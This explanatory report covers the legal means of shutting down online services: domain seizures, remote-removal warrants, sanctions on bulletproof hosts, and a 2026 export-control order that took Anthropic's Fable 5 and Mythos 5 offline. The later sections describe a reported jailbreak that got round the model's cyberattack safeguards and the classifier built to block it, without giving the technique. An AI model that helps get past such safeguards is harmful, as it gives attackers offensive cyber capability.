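A judge can decide this quickly because the applicant has already done most of the preparation. In the Amadey-StealC case, Microsoft's lawyers filed draft orders with several of their motions. Investigators had already analysed the malware and linked its servers, with help from security companies and European police. Microsoft says AI tools, including its own Copilot, cut some of the analysis from hours or days to minutes. The investigators still had to find the infrastructure and collect sworn evidence that a judge would accept.

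Once a case exists, later steps can be faster. During the Lumma case, Microsoft hoped the court would appoint a monitor who could quickly authorise the company to seize new domain names as the criminals registered them. This arrangement would help against a known opponent that keeps moving to new domains, but it would not shorten the first investigation of an unfamiliar service.

### Domain seizures and injunctions by the government

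The US government can take a domain name through forfeiture, the legal process by which the state acquires property connected with crime. Prosecutors usually begin with a seizure warrant. A judge can issue one without hearing the owner after finding probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the property is connected with a crime. Rule 41 in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* lets judges consider warrant applications by telephone or electronically, so they can act quickly. The owner can later ask the court to return the property.

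The government used this route against Lumma while Microsoft pursued its civil case. On May 19, 2025, it seized two domain names that customers used to log in to the service. Lumma's administrators announced three replacements on May 20, and the government seized those the next day, according to the Justice Department. Two warrants covered all five names. The second seizure took only a day because investigators already understood the service and were watching its operators.

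The Attorney General can also ask any federal court for an injunction under 18 USC 1345 to stop certain frauds, including banking and health care offences. The court may act at any time before its final decision to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury" to the United States or the people the case is meant to protect, according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The government does not have to provide security or show injury to its own business. Some courts require it to show probable cause, while others require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, according to JD Supra's *A Brief History of Section 1345*.

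Prosecutors combined this law with a similar one against illegal wiretapping to attack Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam and stole information. On April 4, 2017, they filed a memorandum under seal in Alaska requesting an ex parte order (Justice Department, *U.S. v. Levashov*, 2017). The court's order is dated April 5 (*United States v. Levashov*, U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, 2017). The government had earlier used injunctions against the Coreflood botnet in 2011 and Gameover Zeus in 2014.

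Section 1345 applies only to the conduct it lists. A botnet may flood websites with traffic or steal company secrets without committing the frauds that the statute covers. Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, described this gap in *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets* and supported an amendment covering attacks on 100 or more computers. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber defence, proposed similar wording in *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022). The official text certified by the Government Publishing Office in September 2025 did not contain this wording.

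### Warrants to act on computers remotely

A search warrant normally applies within the judge's own district, which is a problem if investigators do not know where a computer is or need to reach thousands of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* gives both reasons for a 2016 change to the criminal rules. Rule 41(b)(6) now allows a judge in a district connected with the crime to authorise remote searches of computers in other districts, and the seizure or copying of information on them. It applies in two situations:

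- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or information is.
- Investigators are looking into unlawful damage to computers in five or more districts.

Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the people whose computers they searched or whose information they took. They must also carry out each warrant within 14 days, so a long operation may need several.

With a court's authorisation, the FBI removed hackers' code from hundreds of US computers on April 13, 2021. The hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations use to run their own email servers, and left behind *web shells*, small pieces of code that let them return and control a server. Many owners removed the shells after Microsoft announced the attacks on March 2, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI copied one group's remaining shells and removed them by sending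 a command through each shell instructing the server to delete only that shell, according to the Justice Department (2021).

The operation did not repair the flaws in Exchange or remove other malware. The FBI said it had cleaned as many systems as it could, and owners still had to secure their servers. Their email services kept running because the operation targeted the hackers' access to the machines.

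A later operation removed PlugX, malware that hackers working for China used to control computers and steal information. French police and the security company Sekoia.io led the effort, using a command that made the malware delete itself. The FBI first tested the command to confirm that it would not interfere with the computers' legitimate functions. Between August 2024 and January 3, 2025, nine warrants allowed the FBI to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Justice Department. The Record reported that the authorities delayed public disclosure until January.

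These warrants work well for removing hostile code from a victim's machine, but it is less clear that they could justify switching off a whole service that the computer's owner wants to keep. Rule 41(b)(6) refers to searching storage and to seizing or copying information, and does not mention disabling computers. The FBI copied the Exchange web shells before deleting them, which made the deletion resemble a conventional seizure. A judge might not accept the same reasoning for a command that stopped every program on a server. Operations on computers abroad raise a further question of authority, and the FBI's part of the PlugX operation was limited to computers in the United States.

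### Collateral damage and services that return

A court that hears only one side can underestimate the harm its order will cause. In 2014 a court order gave Microsoft control of domains belonging to No-IP, which provides internet addresses for customers whose connections change frequently. Criminals used some of the addresses, but legitimate users far outnumbered them. The order allowed Microsoft to block only the malicious addresses, but Microsoft's systems could not properly handle the legitimate traffic. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, reported widespread disruption to legitimate customers. No-IP said Microsoft had never contacted it about the malicious addresses. A small firm that reached its chatbot through a No-IP address could have lost service without being accused of anything.

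A takedown can also stop too little, because the server behind a seized domain name keeps running and its operators can connect it to a new name. According to SecurityWeek, Lumma's developer believed that police had also hacked one of its servers, but said they could not seize it because of the country it was in. Hundreds of new control addresses appeared in the weeks after the takedown. Lumma also relied less on Cloudflare, an internet company that had helped with the takedown, and used other providers for many of its domains.

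Estimates of Lumma's recovery time vary with what researchers counted. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that the operators had re-established infrastructure within days and saw no sign of Lumma's customers abandoning the service. Trend Micro, another security company, saw the infrastructure expanding again within weeks. It recorded only a slight, brief fall in the number of accounts Lumma targeted among its own customers, though that count may not reflect the number of victims worldwide.

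Lumma was disrupted more when someone published personal details about its alleged core members in 2025. Trend Micro recorded a marked decline in Lumma's activity as many of its customers moved to rival services, including StealC. Activity began rising again in the week of October 20. Eight months later, StealC became one of the two targets of Microsoft's Miami case, so stopping one service had not ended demand for what it sold.

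Waledac stayed offline for much longer. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported in September 2010 that communications within the botnet were still down and that the company had seen no new infections since February. Microsoft credited both the surprise court order and the technical work against direct connections between infected computers. But the people behind a botnet can build another. US prosecutors said in 2018 that Peter Levashov, the defendant in the Kelihos case, had also operated Waledac.

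DanaBot, another malware service, returned about six months after an international police operation disrupted it in May 2025. Its new control system used addresses on Tor, a network that hides where servers are, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). No domain registry controls Tor addresses, so a court cannot order one to disable them.

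## What can sanctions law switch off?

Sanctions law stops a digital service by cutting off its suppliers. A US sanctions designation names a person or company and forbids all Americans to deal with that target, whereas the court orders that Microsoft obtains list particular domain names or servers. The target's US host, registrar and bank must all stop serving it, even without individual orders. The main statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977.

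### From a declared emergency to a blocked company

Sanctions under IEEPA usually take five steps:

1. The President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. At least a substantial part of the threat's source must lie outside the United States.
2. The President issues an executive order defining the conduct or people it covers. The order normally leaves the choice of targets to the Treasury.
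3. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) *designates* people and companies that meet the order's criteria and adds them to a public list.
4. Designation *blocks* the target's property. Anyone in the United States who holds it, and any US person who holds it elsewhere, must freeze it and report it to OFAC.
5. US persons must stop dealing with the target. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

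The first two steps are often complete before a new danger appears. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have kept it in force, so OFAC can designate a new target without repeating those steps. Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the President must consult Congress where possible and report to it immediately, but does not need its approval.

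OFAC's regulations define "property" to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever", so a cloud subscription counts. A company is also blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it. Suppose the small firm with the customer-service chatbot is foreign, and two blocked people own 30% and 25% of it. The firm is not on any sanctions list, but its US cloud company must stop hosting the chatbot and its US registrar must not renew its domain name. Neither may simply refund the firm's prepaid fees, because that money is now frozen.

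The government can also act before it has finished gathering evidence. IEEPA lets it block property "during the pendency of an investigation", a power Congress added after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The power is quick enough for an emergency, but a target may wait a long time for a court to examine the evidence. In February 2006 OFAC used it to freeze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity it suspected of funding Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009, three and a half years into the freeze, that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant and had not given the charity adequate notice.

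IEEPA requires a link to a foreign country or person in two places. The threat must come substantially from abroad, and the government can block or prohibit dealings only in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If an American company lost control of its own model on American servers, the government would struggle to meet either condition. Foreign customers' contracts might count as a foreign interest in property, but they would not make the threat foreign.

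### Why providers comply at once

A US provider that keeps serving a blocked customer risks a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed figure to $377,700 by January 2025. OFAC can impose these penalties under strict liability, without proving that the provider knew about the violation. For wilful violations, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years.

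IEEPA also protects a provider from lawsuits over anything it does in good faith to comply. If a cloud company keeps serving a customer who pays $1,000 a month, a single violation could cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas it has a strong defence to any claim if it closes the account because it honestly misread the sanctions. Most compliance departments will therefore close the account before consulting OFAC.

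A blocked person can ask OFAC to remove the designation or to license particular dealings, and can challenge the decision in federal court. OFAC gives no warning before it designates someone, since the target could use the time to move assets.

### Sanctions on hosting companies

President Obama's Executive Order 13694, issued in April 2015, is the basis for most US cyber sanctions. It covers cyber activity from abroad that threatens the United States and has one of several listed aims, such as disrupting critical infrastructure or stealing trade secrets. An amendment in January 2025 added ransomware. Another, in June 2025, limited the order's main grounds for sanctions to foreign persons, so they cannot be used against an American who runs a dangerous service.

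OFAC can use the order against attackers and against companies that gave material or technological support to their activity. In 2025 the Treasury applied this to *bulletproof hosts*, companies that rent out servers and ignore complaints from victims and the authorities.

On February 11, 2025, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host whose customers included the ransomware group LockBit. The US designated the company and two of its administrators, according to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). The UK also sanctioned a British front company, XHOST, and named six employees, according to the government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*. This was the first time Australia had used cyber sanctions against an organisation. Canadian police had raided a LockBit member's home in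 2022 and found that he was using Zservers, The Record reported.

The day after the announcement, Dutch police raided a data centre in Amsterdam and took 127 Zservers machines offline. Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers* quotes the police as saying that their investigation had lasted more than a year, so it began long before the sanctions.

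The case of Aeza Group, a hosting company in St. Petersburg, better shows what sanctions do by themselves. Its customers included the operators of the password-stealing service Lumma. On July 1, OFAC designated the group, two Russian subsidiaries, four of its leaders and a British company that leased IP addresses to criminals. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* credits Britain's National Crime Agency with helping coordinate the action against the British company.

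Within three weeks, blocks of Aeza's IP addresses began moving to a new network. Silent Push, a security company, found that the network belonged to a firm called Hypercore and had received its network number on July 10. The transfers began on July 20, and the network soon had more than 2,100 addresses. These figures show that the infrastructure survived, but not how many customers Aeza lost or how much the move cost.

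The US and UK sanctioned Hypercore, Aeza's replacement, on November 19, four months after the addresses began to move. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reported that Hypercore was registered in the UK. The two governments also sanctioned front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. Britain added Aeza Group itself to its Russia sanctions only then, according to Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025), 20 weeks after the US designation.

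The main target that day was Media Land, another Russian host. It had enabled online crime for almost a decade, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. An agency official predicted that the sanctions would make it harder for the company to plan crimes and profit from them. The Australian government's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025) announced matching measures against two companies and two people.

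By 2026 the order had changed in at least one case. In May, European police took down the website and other infrastructure of First VPN Service, which hid the origin of ransomware attacks. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* describes the sanctions that followed. The service's administrator had used false names to buy infrastructure from companies that might have refused him. Sanctions on a service that is already offline can make it harder to rebuild, provided that suppliers recognise who is buying.

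OFAC's powers work best against a target that depends on American companies. If a foreign AI service ran on a US cloud, designation would force the cloud company to cut it off. Aeza could keep operating because it controlled its own network and could find suppliers outside the sanctioning countries.

### The TikTok and WeChat rulings

IEEPA does not let the President regulate certain kinds of communication "directly or indirectly", even in an emergency. One exception protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. Another protects the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films and artworks.

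In August 2020 President Trump issued orders under IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok for video and WeChat for messaging. The Commerce Department then said it would prohibit US app stores from offering the apps, and US companies from hosting them or carrying their traffic under special arrangements. The WeChat measures and the ban on new TikTok downloads were due to start on September 20, and the other TikTok measures on November 12.

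Courts stopped both plans before they took effect. In San Francisco, Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat measures at the request of a group of users. She relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech because many Chinese-speaking Americans had no practical substitute for the app. The ruling did not depend on IEEPA's exception for informational materials.

That exception decided the TikTok case. On September 27 Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban, which the government had postponed by a week. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not what users said. Nichols thought TikTok would probably win because the ban's purpose and effect were to stop Americans from exchanging videos, messages and other protected material through the app. The government's distinction failed because the statute bars regulating such material even "indirectly".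 In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the hosting and traffic restrictions on similar grounds, in a suit by three TikTok creators. Nichols blocked them too in December.

President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a separate law to force TikTok's sale or removal, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

IEEPA can still stop some foreign software. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus products in the United States and gave it until September 29 to stop sending updates to existing customers. The department acted under Executive Order 13873, issued under IEEPA in 2019 to address technology from foreign adversaries. Antivirus software examines files on a customer's computer, so it is much less likely to qualify for the informational-materials exception than a video-sharing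 app.

A chatbot falls between the two because it produces text for people to read but can also write and run programs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a lawsuit filed in June 2026 over the government order that led Anthropic to disable two models. The plaintiff argues that one of them, Fable, is informational material, as are its answers. The government could reply that it wants to stop what the model does, not suppress its answers. A similar distinction failed in the TikTok case, though the government's argument would be stronger if the model were carrying out cyberattacks.

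### Software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user might deposit 100 units in a shared pool, receive a secret key, and later use the key to withdraw 100 units to a different account. If enough people use the pool, an observer cannot match deposits to withdrawals. OFAC designated Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds.

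The pools are *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that run automatically when someone uses them. The developers could originally change the pools, but in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they permanently gave up that ability for at least 20 of them. After that, nobody could alter, remove or restrict those programs.

Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Treasury*. IEEPA lets OFAC block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett wrote that property, in its ordinary sense, is something a person can own, and an owner can normally use a thing and keep others from using it. No one could do either with the unchangeable programs, so the court held that they were not property and OFAC could not block them.

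The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The judges found that the programs were neither, and that every example in OFAC's list was in any case something a person could own. They did not defer to the Treasury's reading, because five months earlier the Supreme Court had ended the requirement that courts defer to agencies in this way.

Willett also noted that the programs kept running despite the designation, and the North Koreans could still collect their money. The mixer had lawful users too. One of the six plaintiffs had used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would target him. The ruling did not protect programs that developers could still change, since the developers could disconnect those if ordered to. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

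*Van Loon* would not help the operator of an ordinary hosted AI model, who owns or rents the servers and can refuse any user. An open-weight model is more like the mixer, because its developer cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. But each copy still runs on a machine that is somebody's property, whereas a blockchain program has no single machine that an owner could switch off.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

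President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation". The majority said that regulating something does not normally include taxing it, and that Congress mentions duties explicitly when it wants to let a President impose them. IEEPA lists nine verbs, including "block", "direct and compel" and "prohibit", and the majority treated each as a distinct power. In almost 50 years, no President had read them to include a power to tax.

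The ruling supports the use of IEEPA for ordinary sanctions. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the statute allows, and cited earlier presidential orders of both kinds. OFAC's designation of a foreign hosting company therefore has a much stronger legal basis than the tariffs did.

A novel use, such as an order to a US developer to withdraw its model from everyone, would be harder to defend. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that a President who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authority from Congress, even under an emergency statute. Only those three justices adopted this reasoning, so it does not bind lower courts. Three others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text, and under that approach the President would still need statutory language that covers the order. "Direct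 and compel" might fit a shutdown order better than "regulate" fitted a tariff. But the order would still have to concern property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the exception for informational materials would still apply.

Harvard Law Review finds other obstacles to using sanctions against a hosted US model. Executive Order 13873, the basis for the Kaspersky ban, was designed for technology entering the United States, not for American technology that foreigners use. OFAC also has no close equivalent of the *is-informed letter*, a notice with which the Commerce Department can immediately impose an export licence requirement on one company. OFAC can still restrict services delivered over the internet, as it already does with some cloud services to Russia.

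An unlawful order can stay in force for a long time. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but courts paused those rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months. A developer under a shutdown order might not get relief as quickly as TikTok did.

### How the EU and the UK decide

European and British sanctions also freeze a target's assets and forbid others to supply it, but different people make the decision.

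| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OFAC, under a presidential order | The Council, where all 27 governments must normally agree | One minister, usually the Foreign Secretary |
| When it takes effect | On designation | On publication or the next day | On designation |
| Quicker route | Blocking during an investigation | A written vote without a meeting | Temporary designation of someone an ally has already sanctioned |
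| Where to challenge it | OFAC, then a federal court | The EU's General Court | The minister, then the High Court |

A UK minister normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a target took part in the relevant conduct before designating it. Since 2022, a quicker route has allowed the minister to copy a designation by the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada for 56 days, and to extend it once for another 56, while officials prepare the usual evidence. The UK still delayed listing Aeza Group for 20 weeks, although this route was available.

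British law can also require companies to block a service directly. Since April 2022, the UK's Russia sanctions have required internet access providers to take reasonable steps to stop people in the UK from reaching websites run by certain designated persons. App stores must take similar steps to block those persons' apps, and social networks must do so for their posts. The EU imposed a comparable ban on the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik.

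EU sanctions need the agreement of 27 governments, which makes them harder to keep secret. The EU's highest court has accepted that a first asset freeze should come as a surprise, because a warned target will move its money. In May 2025 the Council sanctioned two Moldovan brothers and their company, PQHosting. The brothers were behind Stark Industries, a hosting provider that attackers linked to Russia had often used. News of the sanctions had leaked almost two weeks earlier, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). In the meantime, Stark's network assets passed to a new brand, the.hosting, under the Dutch company WorkTitans.

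The sanctions also missed one of Stark's two main connections to the internet, a Dutch provider called MIRhosting. *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) quotes Recorded Future's view that the changes were probably an attempt to hide who owned the network and keep it running. Recorded Future also covers the case in its own report, *One Step Ahead*.

EU sanctions bind everyone in the Union, but national authorities must enforce them. On May 18, 2026, a year after the listing, Dutch financial investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested the two men they believe controlled WorkTitans. They accuse the men of making economic resources available to sanctioned persons. One of them, MIRhosting's founder Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions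 appeared. If he is right about the timing, prosecutors will need to show that the sanctioned brothers benefited afterwards.

Freezing a host's IP addresses does not necessarily disconnect it either. RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam organisation that registers IP addresses for Europe and neighbouring regions, must freeze the registrations of sanctioned holders. It sought an exemption, arguing that addresses are not economic resources, but the Dutch foreign ministry said there was no legal basis for one, according to CENTR, an association of domain registries. A freeze prevents the holder from transferring the registration, but other networks can still carry traffic to the addresses unless a separate law requires them to stop.

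### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

US sanctions can interrupt services to someone the host country considers a legitimate official. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The United States designated the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, the same month.

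In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as evidence that the US government could use an American supplier to disable an international court.

Microsoft, however, said it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. This statement confirms that Khan lost access, but not whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him. The two accounts conflict less than the dispute over them suggests, because the Associated Press was describing one man's mailbox, while Microsoft's denial concerned its service to the court as a whole.

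The distinction matters in law because the United States had designated Khan, not the court. Microsoft could continue to supply the court, but the sanctions also prohibit providing services for a blocked person's benefit, and Khan's mailbox was arguably such a service even though his employer paid for it. A lawyer could answer that email is a personal communication, which IEEPA exempts. But a provider has little reason to test that argument, because it faces strict liability for continuing the service and has immunity if it complies in good faith.

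In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

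## Can export controls take an AI model offline?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's AI models offline worldwide in under five hours. Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad or sharing them with foreigners. Unlike sanctions under IEEPA, they don't require a declared emergency or a designated target. The US government had previously applied them to AI mainly by limiting sales of advanced chips. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

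### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable several times and heard no objection.

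On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

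In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either of two AI models "to any destination worldwide" or providing them to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.

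This requirement did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and the company's. Fox Business reported that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

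Officials had concerns besides the jailbreak. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

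Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) presented the jailbreak as minor. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the demonstration it reviewed had identified a few simple, already known software flaws. After further tests, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every model it tested could do the same, including its less capable Haiku 4.5.

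Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at the company's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best evidence, because withdrawing Fable 5 protects very little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more persistent attacker might have obtained more with the same technique.

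In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such analysis was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

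### Access returned in stages

On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

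Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during programming work. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that the company had agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, among other commitments. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

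The order may also have affected Anthropic's main competitor. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

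The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. A June 2 executive order had set up voluntary cooperation on new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Kessler's testimony supports the think tank's argument. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. However, OpenAI described its limited release as part of its continuing work with the government, and it might have agreed even without seeing how Anthropic was treated.

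### How one letter can impose a licence requirement

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can restrict a technology for every exporter by publishing a rule, but sending an is-informed letter to a single company is faster. BIS has often sent such letters privately to US chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

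The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. The licence requirement lasts until BIS revises or withdraws it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), though the company can apply for a licence through a BIS website. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

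Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

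The letter's worldwide scope fits section 744.22(b) poorly, since a Canadian programmer or a British government tester is not an obvious route to Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner. Commerce could answer that a narrower ban would be easy to evade, because a spy can open an account through a front company in a friendly country.

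Section 4817 has no list of countries, which makes it a better basis for a worldwide control. But it applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, so a challenger could ask whether that process ever identified these models.

A separate rule extends export controls to people inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. This is called a *deemed export*, and it occurs only when there is a "release" of technology or source code to the foreign person. The order's effect on foreign users and employees in the United States depended on this rule.

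### Is using a hosted model an export?

A hosted model stays on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the source code or the *weights*, the numerical parameters the model learned in training. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one either.

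BIS had also considered cloud services in three advisory opinions, which companies have relied on for years. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains them:

- In 2009, BIS concluded that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer uses it to create controlled technology and then downloads the result.
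- In 2011, it concluded that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, it concluded that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of that software.

The 2014 opinion addresses the situation most similar to a hosted AI model, online stores whose customers run an application on the seller's servers (BIS, 2014). If the same reasoning applied to Fable 5, a user in Toronto would be using the model without receiving it. But each opinion addressed particular facts, and the reasoning may not extend to a model that, unlike ordinary cloud software, can write new attack code on request.

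Commerce's best counterargument is probably based on *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If access lets a competitor reproduce much of what the model can do, providing access starts to resemble transferring the technology.

Harvard Law Review compares AI models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and can read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort. On this view, access to a model should not count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy the model.

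The weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself", fit export law better. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers, who never receive them. It would mainly have applied to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. A Biden administration rule would have controlled the export of some weights, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

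### Could the answers be the controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggests the government could treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools. If Fable 5 gave a user abroad working instructions for building such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology. The provider would clearly have released it, because the user could read it.

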